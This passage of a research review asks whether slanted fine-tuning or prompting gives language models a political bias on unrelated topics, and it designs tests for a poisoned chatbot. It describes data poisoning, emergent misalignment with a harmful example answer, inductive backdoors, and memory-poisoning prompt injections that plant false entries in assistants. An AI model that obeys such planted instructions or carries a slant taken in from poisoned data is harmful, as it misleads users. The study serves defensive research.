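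Test questions can take different formats, however close they are to the poisoned examples. A forced choice between two statements is easy to score, but it makes the model take a side that it might otherwise avoid. Open answers are closer to what users see. Tasks such as writing a story or ranking job applicants from public and private employers matter most in practice, because the user has not asked for an opinion and may not notice one. A slant that appears only in forced choices is weak evidence of a general rule.

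The most informative prompts are those where the competing explanations predict different answers. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a model a series of sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 minus 60. A model that copies the pattern answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. A question about a privately funded broadcaster would provide a similar test for the poisoned chatbot. If it has a habit of attacking broadcasters, it should criticise this one, but if it has learned a rule against state money, it should mildly approve.

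Even a broad slant doesn't show which rule the model has learned. Hostility to state schools could reflect distrust of public institutions, a conservative outlook or a habit of complaining about everything. Questions about private companies test whether the model complains about everything. Questions about immigration or gun laws help to separate a conservative outlook from a narrower distrust of public institutions.

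### Rival explanations and how to rule them out

A slant on an unrelated topic can have causes other than a learned rule. For example, the model may have copied a style. Researchers often use a second language model to judge open answers, and this judge may rate dry think-tank prose as right-wing whatever it argues. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of slanted answers, then checked the judge's scores against forced choices, which a program can mark by matching letters. Testers should also swap the order of the options, in case the model favours the first.

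In forced-choice tests, a simple word association can look like a general rule. Some of the models that Graham and colleagues trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose starboard over port. This was probably a shallow association between words and had little to do with politics.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less careful in general. Earlier research, cited by Graham and colleagues, found that almost any fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, and a less careful model might insult schools, hospitals and private firms alike. To check for this, the tester fine-tunes another copy for the same number of steps on neutral conversations, such as ones about gardening. A copy trained on balanced arguments about the broadcaster makes a stricter comparison, but balance is hard to achieve. In Graham and colleagues' study, balanced answers about economics still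 moved the model to the right.

Most models already lean one way before anyone tries to poison them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested four models and found that they leaned left on almost every topic. The tester therefore has to measure the model before fine-tuning it, and should also train a copy in the opposite direction. Suppose the original model disparages public institutions in 10 per cent of its answers. Training it against the broadcaster raises this to 24 per cent, and training a copy in the broadcaster's favour raises it to 16 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore added 10 points on average, and the direction of the training moved the result only 4 points above or below that average.

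The training examples may also contain the general rule without the tester noticing. In the hypothetical conversations, users argue that nobody can trust an institution that depends on state money. A model that goes on to disparage state schools may only be applying a principle that it saw two hundred times. Keyword filters can remove conversations that mention schools or hospitals, and Graham and colleagues combined such a filter with reading the answers themselves, but no list of topics would catch this argument. For a cleaner experiment, the tester would delete the argument and keep only complaints about the broadcaster's own programmes and staff.

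The model may also have learned to give in, because many users kept arguing until the chatbot agreed. Test prompts should therefore be neutral, and some should come from a user who likes public institutions. A model that has only learned to give in will soon agree with that user and praise the schools.

A few-shot baseline helps to show what training adds. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the prompt of the model before fine-tuning and gave it the same test questions. If its answers already criticise schools, the model can make the connection from the examples alone, and training contributed only the remaining difference between it and the fine-tuned model. They also included questions where politics should make no difference, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. A large shift there would suggest that fine-tuning had changed the model's answers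 more generally.

### Two invented models

Suppose a tester fine-tunes models A and B on different versions of the two hundred conversations, and a control model on neutral conversations. The table gives the percentage of slanted answers, based on 200 independent answers per cell.

| Test | Control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompts | 10 | 92 | 58 |
| Paraphrases | 10 | 76 | 57 |
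| New questions about the broadcaster | 10 | 40 | 49 |
| State schools and the public insurer, open answers | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| State schools and the public insurer, forced choice | 14 | 15 | 37 |
| Stories with a dishonest librarian | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Private companies, open answers | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Model B generalises more than Model A, although Model A looks more badly poisoned in the first two rows. Model A has memorised the conversations and acquired a topic habit, since it is also hostile in 40 per cent of its answers to new questions about the broadcaster. Its slant almost disappears on other topics. Model B recites the conversations less, but it disparages schools and the insurer about three times as often as the control does, and its stories are slanted too.

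An overall score would hide the difference between the two models, because they average 40 and 42 per cent across the first six rows, although only B's results support the hypothesis. The last row helps to identify B's rule. B treats private companies much as the control does, so it has not simply become rude about everything. The table cannot show whether B has become more conservative on other issues, such as immigration.

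Model A's result on schools does not rule out a general slant. With 200 answers from each model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between 11 and 10 per cent runs from about minus 5 to plus 7 points, so a small general effect could easily go undetected.

### How many answers, and how many training runs?

The figure of 200 answers comes from a standard calculation. Suppose that the control is hostile in 10 per cent of its answers and the poisoned model in 20 per cent. The number of answers needed from each is

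$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8\big]}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} = 196$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, or one false alarm in twenty when there is no real difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, or detecting a real difference of this size four times out of five. The required number of answers rises quickly as the slant gets subtler, and distinguishing 10 per cent from 12 per cent takes about 3,800 per model.

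These answers have to be independent, but ten answers to the same question usually are not. If the correlation between answers to one question is 0.3, a set with ten answers per question must be $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large, so a test that needed 200 independent answers would need 740. Giving both models the same questions removes some of this increase, because an awkward question affects both. A tester who tries twenty unrelated topics at the 5 per cent level should expect one false alarm even if the conversations had no effect, so it is best to fix the main topics in advance.

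The test needs several training runs, because the hypothesis is about what such conversations do to models in general, and collecting more answers from one run only measures that one model more precisely. Suppose that the hostile rate varies between runs of the same training with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the tester compares one poisoned run with one control run, this variation alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 7 points. A gap of 10 points could then easily be luck, however many answers the tester collects. With five runs on each side and 200 answers from each run, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 3.5 points, and the same gap becomes fairly convincing. A few more runs would be safer, since five give only a rough idea of how much runs vary.

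The tester should also repeat the experiment on more than one starting model. Wen and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to versions of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some versions became more likely to give harmful answers on other subjects, while others became slightly safer. Five runs from one starting model could therefore agree and still be misleading.

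### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what retraining would show without actually doing it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, write the influence of training example $m$ on a behaviour $\phi$ as

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_m$$

In the hypothetical case, $\phi$ could be the model's hostility to state schools, and $w_m$ is how heavily example $m$ counts in training. The last term, $\nabla_\theta \ell_m$, is the gradient of the example's training loss, and it has a minus sign because training moves the weights against it. $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move in each direction. The first term, $\nabla_\theta \phi$, measures how much a change in the weights would affect the hostility.

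Tracing an answer to the training texts that most influenced it could help to separate memorised replies from a general rule. If a hostile answer about schools traces back to the conversations about the broadcaster, the slant has probably spread from one topic to the other. If it traces back to old newspaper columns about schools, the conversations may have had little to do with it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this method to a chatbot's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion, the most influential texts were related to it in meaning, and the top one was a passage from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew.

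The estimates are rough, though. The formula describes a tiny change around the finished model, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method did poorly on most of their tests. One reason they give is that a change in the weights does not reliably correspond to a change in behaviour.

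Paulo and colleagues got better results and checked them by retraining. They first fine-tuned a model on bad career advice, and about 45 per cent of its answers to a broad set of questions were then harmful or otherwise misaligned. Retraining without a random fifth of the advice barely changed that share. Leaving out the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and leaving out the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. They trained twelve models for each condition, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But it is not clear from the scores why some examples mattered more, and the ranking differed from one model to another.

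A text that influences a behaviour may not be enough to cause it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced broad misbehaviour to web documents, then fine-tuned models on a selection of them rewritten as questions and answers. The models did not develop the broad misbehaviour when the rewriting kept the original content and tone, but they did when a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents.

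### Internal activations

If a poisoned model used the same internal units to disparage the broadcaster, the schools and the library, that would suggest it had learned a general rule. To look for such shared units, Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models towards left-wing and right-wing views on six political topics, then compared their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. About 4 per cent of the units they examined differed strongly on every topic, and under 1 per cent did so on only some.

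They then copied activations from a right-leaning model into the original model as it generated answers. Copying the general units moved its answers to the right on all topics, whereas copying the topic-specific units mainly affected their own topic. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the intervention changes the answers. However, the general group was nearly seven times as large, which may partly explain its wider effect.

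Finding a trace of the training inside a model is much weaker evidence of a general rule. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning, as the models read the first few words of random web pages. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the differences pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments", although the pages had nothing to do with finance. A poisoned chatbot could likewise show traces of the broadcaster while reading a cake recipe, without those traces affecting what it writes about cakes or schools. The paper attributes such traces to overfitting on very uniform examples, and mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of them.

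Similar caution applies to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. A probe might detect hostility to public institutions only because the model can recognise it in other people's writing. To connect the probe's reading to a learned rule, the tester would have to alter those activations and see whether the answers about schools changed.

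## What do repeated ideological exchanges do within a conversation or a stored memory?

Repeating an opinion to a chatbot can change what it writes later in the same conversation, and with some models the change extends to subjects nobody had raised. Stored memory can carry the effect into the same person's later conversations, but neither the repetition nor the memory changes the model other people use.

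### How a model picks up a pattern from its prompt

If a prompt already contains several answers that disparage public institutions, a language model is likely to continue with one that the same writer might have given. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat this as evidence adding up for a persona, meaning a coherent character or outlook that shapes many answers at once. For a persona $c$, its absence $c'$ and a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives

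$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the model's starting point, which comes from training. The second is how much better the persona's presence explains the prompt than its absence does. They model the second term as growing in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so each new example adds a little less than the one before.

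Even so, the persona's probability can rise abruptly. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and the second term equals $\sqrt{N}$. Four examples raise it to only 7 per cent, but sixteen raise it to 36 per cent and sixty-four to 97 per cent. A user who repeats the same argument might see no effect at first and then a sudden change.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on small models with up to 128 examples. Each example was a question about whether the model would make a certain statement, followed by the answer of a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Their full formula, which also covers direct changes to a model's activations, closely predicted the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. But the test questions concerned the same persona as the examples, so the results show how a model adopts a persona, but not whether complaints about one broadcaster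 would be enough to suggest a whole political outlook.

The formula also explains why the effect ends with the conversation. A new conversation contains no examples, so the second term disappears and the persona returns to 1 per cent.

### Political examples in a prompt

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, measured how far a prompt can move a model's political answers. They expanded a 20-item questionnaire from 1996 to 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. One question asks whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art. For each model, they compared the answers after a left-wing prompt with those after a right-wing one.

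The researchers began with eight small models that they ran themselves (Llama 3, Llama 3.1, TinyLlama, DeepSeek 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2 7B) and three from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano). For the last experiment, they dropped the small models and added GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Where the slant came from | Which models moved |
|---|---|
| System prompt telling the model to answer as someone on the left or right | Gemma 2 and both GPT-5 models clearly, Mistral on personal freedom, most others little or inconsistently |
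| System prompt with positions on nine topics, such as guns and immigration | Much the same |
| User prompt with four political questions already answered | Most models, mainly on economic freedom, with Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models moving on both scales |
| The same, with one to nine answered questions | The more questions, the larger the shift |
| The same, with the test questions reversed | Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models as before, most others in the wrong political direction |
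| Nine answered questions, with test questions in both wordings and six languages | The GPT-5 models on both scales in every language, most others mainly on personal freedom, Llama 3.3 70B hardly at all in English |

Answered questions worked better than instructions, even though the questions and answers never named an ideology. The researchers wrote two opposite questions for each topic, so that the left-wing answer was sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No" and a model could not just copy the more common word.

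The reversed test questions are the most important check. A model that had adopted a left-wing outlook should change its "Yes" to "No" when a question asks for the opposite policy. Most of the models did not do this consistently, so their earlier shifts are poor evidence of a political outlook. The researchers suspect that some models were trained on similar questionnaires and were responding to the form of the question.

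The results for the GPT-5 models are more convincing because they held up under both the reversal and the change of language. The paper concludes that newer frontier models adapt more reliably than small or old ones. Size cannot fully explain this, though, because Gemma 2, with only two billion parameters, changed its answers while the 70-billion-parameter Llama hardly did.

Two features of the design limit what even the GPT-5 results can show about a general rule. The main measure counts only which answer is more probable, so a change from 49 to 51 per cent counts as a full reversal. In several of the experiments, the average probability of "Yes" moved much less than this measure did. The nine example topics also overlap with the test, since abortion is one of them and also appears in the original questionnaire. Some of the shift may therefore have been on topics that the model had just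 seen answered.

### Does a view on one topic affect another?

In ordinary use, people tell a chatbot their views but do not write its replies. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, imitated this with 7,500 scripted conversations across six systems. In the abortion conversations, the user revealed a view over seven turns, asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. The user then asked the chatbot to estimate their general ideology and changed the subject to gun control.

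Five of the six systems moved towards the user's side on abortion when they answered. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered. On a scale where 10 means legal in every case, its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. The other four answered less than a quarter of the time, so their shifts are harder to interpret. The sixth system, Google's Gemma, always refused to answer.

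Only Grok 4.3 carried the slant over to gun control, where its answers to the most liberal and most conservative users differed by about one point on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.5 answered almost all the gun questions and showed practically no difference, although it had just placed the users correctly on a scale from conservative to liberal. A chatbot can evidently work out someone's general outlook without applying it to the next topic. This counts against the idea that a user's repeated opinions automatically produce a broad slant, at least in a conversation of this length.

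Longer contexts may have wider effects. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models political books and other texts of up to 80,000 words, then asked 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and plastic bags. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5 on 13.5 per cent. GPT-5 changed far more of its answers, 55 per cent, after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, but those answers were on the topics it had debated.

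To test whether the books worked by supplying arguments on the survey topics, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each topic. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading conservative texts, whether the texts were intact or had 200 sentences per topic blanked out. A book's general tone may therefore matter more than its statements on a topic such as guns. However, relevant passages may have remained, because a long book can make the same point in more than 200 sentences and the automatic measure of similarity could have missed some.

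### Narrow harmful examples

Researchers have also looked for broad effects from harmful, non-political examples. They first found that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues later reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) that examples in a prompt can also cause it, and that telling the model to prioritise the context makes it worse.

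*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect of harmful examples depends on how they are presented. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. When the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, 31 per cent of Gemini's answers were misaligned after the financial examples and 32 per cent after the sporting ones, compared with less than 1 per cent in each case when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. The effect was nearly as large on 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, health or crime. For example, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

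More examples did not strengthen the effect. With financial advice, the rate was about 40 per cent for two, four or eight examples, 27 per cent for sixteen and 8 per cent for sixty-four, as Gemini refused more often. These figures come from a single set of examples, so the particular texts may partly explain the decline. Still, they differ from the steady rise in *Political Plasticity*, and suggest that a long run of plainly harmful examples can make a model more likely to refuse, though mild political opinions might not have this effect.

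Other models were much less susceptible. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11 per cent of the time after the financial examples, and Kimi K2.5 did so less than 2 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but with only 32 answers per condition, their true rates could be as high as about 9 per cent. Several open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples.

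In the experiment most relevant to the fifty accounts, Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers in a real conversation history, as if the chatbot had already given them. Gemini then misbehaved on unrelated questions at most 5 per cent of the time, and Grok never did. When the user also asked for the same style and attitude to continue, the rate rose to about half for Gemini and to between 19 and 35 per cent for Grok. A similar request had no bad effect when the answers in the prompt were harmless. So a chatbot that has agreed four times that the broadcaster should close will not necessarily turn against the schools next, but it may if the user asks it to continue in the same spirit.

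### What a stored memory carries over

According to Microsoft, a chatbot's stored memory can include a person's preferred style, details of past projects and explicit rules such as "always respond formally". *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the cycle in two steps, which in slightly different notation are

$$m_k = U(m_{k-1},\, \tau_k), \qquad e_{k+1} = \rho(m_k,\, x_{k+1})$$

After conversation $k$, the system uses its record of that conversation, $\tau_k$, to update the memory from $m_{k-1}$ to $m_k$. When the user makes a new request, $x_{k+1}$, the system retrieves the relevant entries, $e_{k+1}$, from memory. The model receives these entries along with the system prompt $s$ and the current conversation $h$, so the probability of each token $r_t$ in its reply is $M_\theta(r_t \mid s,\, e_{k+1},\, h,\, r_{<t})$.

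The update $U$ can turn a narrow complaint into a general one. Suppose a member of the group repeatedly attacks the public broadcaster. If the system saves "wants the public broadcaster closed", the entry will probably matter only when the subject comes up again. If it saves "distrusts public institutions", the next answer about state schools may be slanted too. To an outsider, the chatbot would appear to have generalised, but the slant would come from one sentence saved in the user's settings.

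Memory seems to make chatbots more agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested models with different kinds of context drawn from those conversations. Memory profiles produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45 per cent rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models mirrored a person's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately from the context. If members of a group stated their politics openly, their views would be easy to infer, but each member would mostly hear their own views repeated.

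An outsider can also plant an entry in another user's stored memory by hiding an instruction in material that the user asks the chatbot to read. In tests described in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), assistants saved false memories in up to 99.8 per cent of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95 per cent with Kimi K2.6. When an assistant retrieved such an entry in a later conversation, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model. That range excludes conversations in which the entry was not retrieved, so the share of all later conversations affected would be lower.

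Companies already try to plant memories in the public's AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had found 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies in fields including health and finance, in 60 days of web links sent by email. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses seeking publicity. The researchers counted attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour it had seen earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. It also gave an example of a political effect, in which an assistant draws all its news from one outlet, but the example is hypothetical.

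A planted memory affects only the account that stores it, so a political group would have to get its entry into each account separately. Memory shared by several people is an exception, and *Is it my preference?* (2026) mentions an attack that contaminates shared memory for the other people using it. Everyone else still gets the unaltered model. The two hundred conversations could change the model for everyone only if they entered training, which may have a larger or smaller effect than a prompt.

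## Does training on a few ideological examples change a model's answers on unrelated topics?

Fine-tuning a model on one-sided answers about a single topic usually changes its answers on other topics, mostly in the same political direction. In one experiment, a hundred examples were enough to cause this shift. But the shift is often modest, varies a lot between models, and can shrink when the training data also contains ordinary material. In these experiments, researchers chose every slanted answer the model was trained on, which users of a public chatbot cannot do.

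### The first direct test

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested this on two old models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They collected about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, without naming a political side. In each run, the researchers fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 answers on one topic, all leaning the same way. To keep the other five topics out of the training data, they removed questions that GPT-3.5 flagged as touching on them.

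GPT-4 then labelled the trained model's answers on every topic as left, neutral or right. The bias score for a topic $t$ is

$$S^{t} = \text{share labelled right} - \text{share labelled left}$$

so it runs from −1 to 1. Before training, GPT-4 labelled 87 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers about the economy as left-leaning and 9 per cent as right-leaning, which gives a score of −0.78. After GPT-3.5 had trained on right-leaning answers about race, its score on the economy was +0.84.

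| Topic tested after right-leaning training on race | GPT-3.5, before and after | Llama-2-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11, +0.83 | −0.06, +0.39 |
| Economy | −0.78, +0.84 | −0.66, +0.68 |
| Gender | −0.85, +0.45 | −0.78, +0.12 |
| Immigration | −0.29, +0.78 | −0.02, +0.09 |
| Science | −0.52, +0.35 | 0.00, +0.16 |

For most other combinations of training topic and test topic, answers also shifted in the intended direction. The exceptions were all small. For example, training Llama-2 on right-leaning answers about immigration moved its answers about guns to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25.

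The training answers did not have to be strongly partisan. GPT-4 labelled only 35 per cent of the science answers meant to lean right as right-leaning, and nearly all the others as neutral. Yet after training on these science answers, GPT-3.5 gave right-leaning answers to 91 per cent of the questions about guns.

The test prompt probably exaggerated these effects. It called for an answer with a distinct political leaning, although it allowed a neutral one, so even a weak preference for the right could decide almost every answer. The scores therefore show which way a model leans when it is prompted to pick a side. The slant might be much smaller when a user asks an ordinary question about gun law.

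Chen and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on smaller sets of the answers about gender. A hundred left-leaning examples moved its scores on the economy and race close to −1, and its score on immigration from about zero to −0.7. A hundred right-leaning examples moved its scores on the economy and race strongly to the right but left immigration almost unchanged. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 500 or 1,000 had progressively less additional effect.

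In another run, the researchers mixed 1,000 examples about gender into 52,000 general-purpose ones, so political examples made up about 2 per cent of the data. The model still shifted substantially, but this run used ten times as many political examples as the smallest one. The researchers do not report a run in which the political examples were both few in number and a small share of the data, as two hundred conversations in a company's training data would be.

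### Did the models only copy partisan phrases?

GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also judged the results. A model might just have picked up stock phrases, such as "individual responsibility", that GPT-4 would recognise as partisan on any topic. If so, its wording changed more than its positions.

Chen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements written by people. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement and receive an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10, as *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) explains. By the test's scoring, left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left, and right-leaning training towards the authoritarian right.

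The researchers also had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge the answers to these statements. By its ratings, right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 to the right by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the training topic, but moved Llama-2 by only 0.03 to 0.34. The lowest figure was for training on race, which had moved Llama-2's score on the economy by 1.34 in the main test. The reply to the objection is therefore strong for GPT-3.5, but much of Llama-2's rightward shift may have depended on the original questions or on GPT-4's judgment.

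A test with single-letter answers is more convincing, because a letter can't contain partisan phrases. Graham and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-4.1, a newer model, after training it on a much smaller amount of political material.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. A Claude model wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each question. The right-leaning answer on taxes emphasises the economic cost of taxing capital, while the left-leaning one emphasises inequality. All the answers used dry academic prose, and the instructions ruled out political parties, politicians and culture-war topics. The researchers read every answer, and all three sets passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning data. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each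 set, going through the data four times.

To measure the effect on a question $q$, they compared the model's political lean before and after training:

$$\text{shift}(q) = L_{\text{after}}(q) - L_{\text{before}}(q)$$

Here $L$ is the average score that a judge model gave to several answers to the question, from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). A positive shift is therefore a move to the left, whereas in Chen and colleagues' scores it is a move to the right.

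Across ten categories outside economics, including criminal justice, the environment, health and history before 1900, right-leaning training shifted the model's answers by an average of −0.186 and left-leaning training by +0.168. A rerun with five answers per question gave shifts of 0.20 in both directions. The original model averaged about 0.58, slightly left of neutral. Right-leaning training moved it to roughly 0.4 and left-leaning training to roughly 0.75, which are clear leans but far from the extremes of the scale.

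In the rerun, right-leaning training had its largest effect on criminal justice (0.32) and its smallest on cultural taste (0.13). It even moved answers about consumer preferences by 0.18. Answers to questions with no obvious political side, such as those about hobbies and games, moved by only 0.02. The models also scored within one percentage point of their earlier results on a set of school mathematics problems, so the training had not damaged their general ability.

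For the single-letter test, the researchers wrote 159 questions with one left-leaning and one right-leaning option. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70 per cent of the time. This fell to 42 per cent after training on right-leaning economics and 59 per cent after balanced economics, and rose to 86 per cent after left-leaning economics. These figures average over both orders of the options. When the right-leaning option always came first, the rightward shift looked about 10 points larger because the trained model was strongly biased towards the first option.

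Changing the tone of the training answers had opposite effects on the two measures. When the researchers rewrote the same economics in an ordinary chatbot's style, the judge's average for right-leaning training moved closer to zero, from −0.20 to −0.13. But in the single-letter test, this version moved the model further to the right, to 33 per cent left-leaning choices. The judge may have scored some of the academic prose as conservative because of its style. A chatbot style, which is closer to that of conversation logs, does not necessarily make the training less effective.

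### From musical taste to criminal justice

GPT-4.1 may have learned an economic argument from the economics answers and applied it to other topics, without adopting a conservative outlook. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-trained model attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than continuing discrimination. A market-minded economist might explain differences in wages the same way.

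The results for musical taste are harder to explain this way. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 questions about music, such as what to play on a long drive or for one's children. The right-coded answers favoured country music, and the left-coded ones favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. No answer mentioned a party, a politician or a policy. Training on these answers produced shifts about as large as training on the economics answers did.

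| Training examples for GPT-4.1 | Right-coded version | Balanced version | Left-coded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 economics answers, academic style | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| The same 200, chatbot style | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| 62 answers on business and finance | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |
| 100 answers on musical taste | −0.22 | Not tested | +0.15 |
| Think-tank texts (147 right, 92 left) | −0.07 | Not tested | +0.11 |

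The figures are average shifts over the ten categories outside economics, and minus means a move to the right.

The music answers also affected the model's results on a questionnaire that was neither American nor written by a language model. The Wahl-O-Mat, a German government website, matches voters to parties by their views on 38 policies. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens. After being trained on a hundred answers praising country music and the like, it agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, with a match of 89 per cent.

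However, the music answers also conveyed values. One recommends songs for children whose lyrics "aren't filthy", which suggests cultural conservatism as much as a taste for country music. The researchers asked six models from different companies to classify the answers without giving them the original labels. The models often labelled an answer neutral, but their other labels matched the researchers' 91 per cent of the time. Many models have evidently already learned to link country music with conservatism.

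The effect was weaker when the political association was weaker. Training on a snobbish preference for classical music moved GPT-4.1 by only about 0.03 on average, and moved it to the left on the environment. Clearer hints can have a large effect. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes models that behaved like Hitler after training on harmless personal details that matched his, such as a love of Wagner.

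Companies could also produce such a slant by accident. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 50 answers in the style of a human-resources consultant who tended to explain problems at work in structural terms and take the affected employee's side. Its answers shifted left by an average of 0.152, about 90 per cent of the shift from training on 200 left-leaning economics answers.

Language models wrote almost all these training answers, but people at organisations such as the Heritage Foundation and the Economic Policy Institute wrote the think-tank texts. Training on these texts shifted GPT-4.1's answers in the expected directions, so the effect does not depend on AI-written text. However, the texts are a weaker test of whether the effect spreads to unrelated topics, because they are openly political and some of the left-leaning ones deal with criminal justice, one of the test categories.

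### What does training add to a prompt?

For their few-shot baseline, Graham and colleagues put the five examples in the original model's prompt and told it to keep their style, perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, the baseline's results came close to those of fine-tuning. On other topics, the result depended on the ideological direction of the examples.

| Direction and test | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning on 200 examples |
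|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, new economics questions | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| Right-leaning, ten other categories | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Left-leaning, new economics questions | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Left-leaning, ten other categories | +0.15 | +0.20 |

With right-leaning examples, the prompt had almost no average effect outside economics, so training caused almost all of the shift. With left-leaning examples, the prompt alone produced about three quarters of the shift. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 already leans left, so five left-leaning answers only need to strengthen an existing tendency.

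The comparison is also uneven, because the prompt contained 5 examples and the training set contained 200. Putting all 200 in the prompt would better isolate the effect of changing the weights. Five examples were sometimes enough to produce a broad change, as the left-leaning results show. A separate check used a published dataset that teaches a model to claim to be conscious. Related attitudes, such as wanting more power, appeared on average in 27 per cent of answers with ten examples in the prompt, compared with 32 per cent after fine-tuning.

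The fifty accounts therefore couldn't reliably predict the effect of training by trying their messages out in a conversation. A right-wing group might see no effect on topics other than the broadcaster, but still shift the model's answers on those topics if the company trained on the group's conversations. A left-wing group's test would predict the effect of training better.

### Where the effect shrinks

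Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten categories, by 0.05 on average, so part of the rightward shift had little to do with right-wing arguments. Relative to this control, the right-leaning answers shifted the model by about 0.15 and the left-leaning ones by about 0.25.

The control matters even more on the Political Compass Test. The original model's economic score was −8.4, where −10 is the far left. Right-leaning academic answers moved it to −4.0, and balanced ones moved it to −3.5. Comparing only the right-trained model with the original would therefore wrongly attribute the shift to right-wing content. Right-leaning answers in chatbot style did have an effect of their own, moving the score to +1.4.

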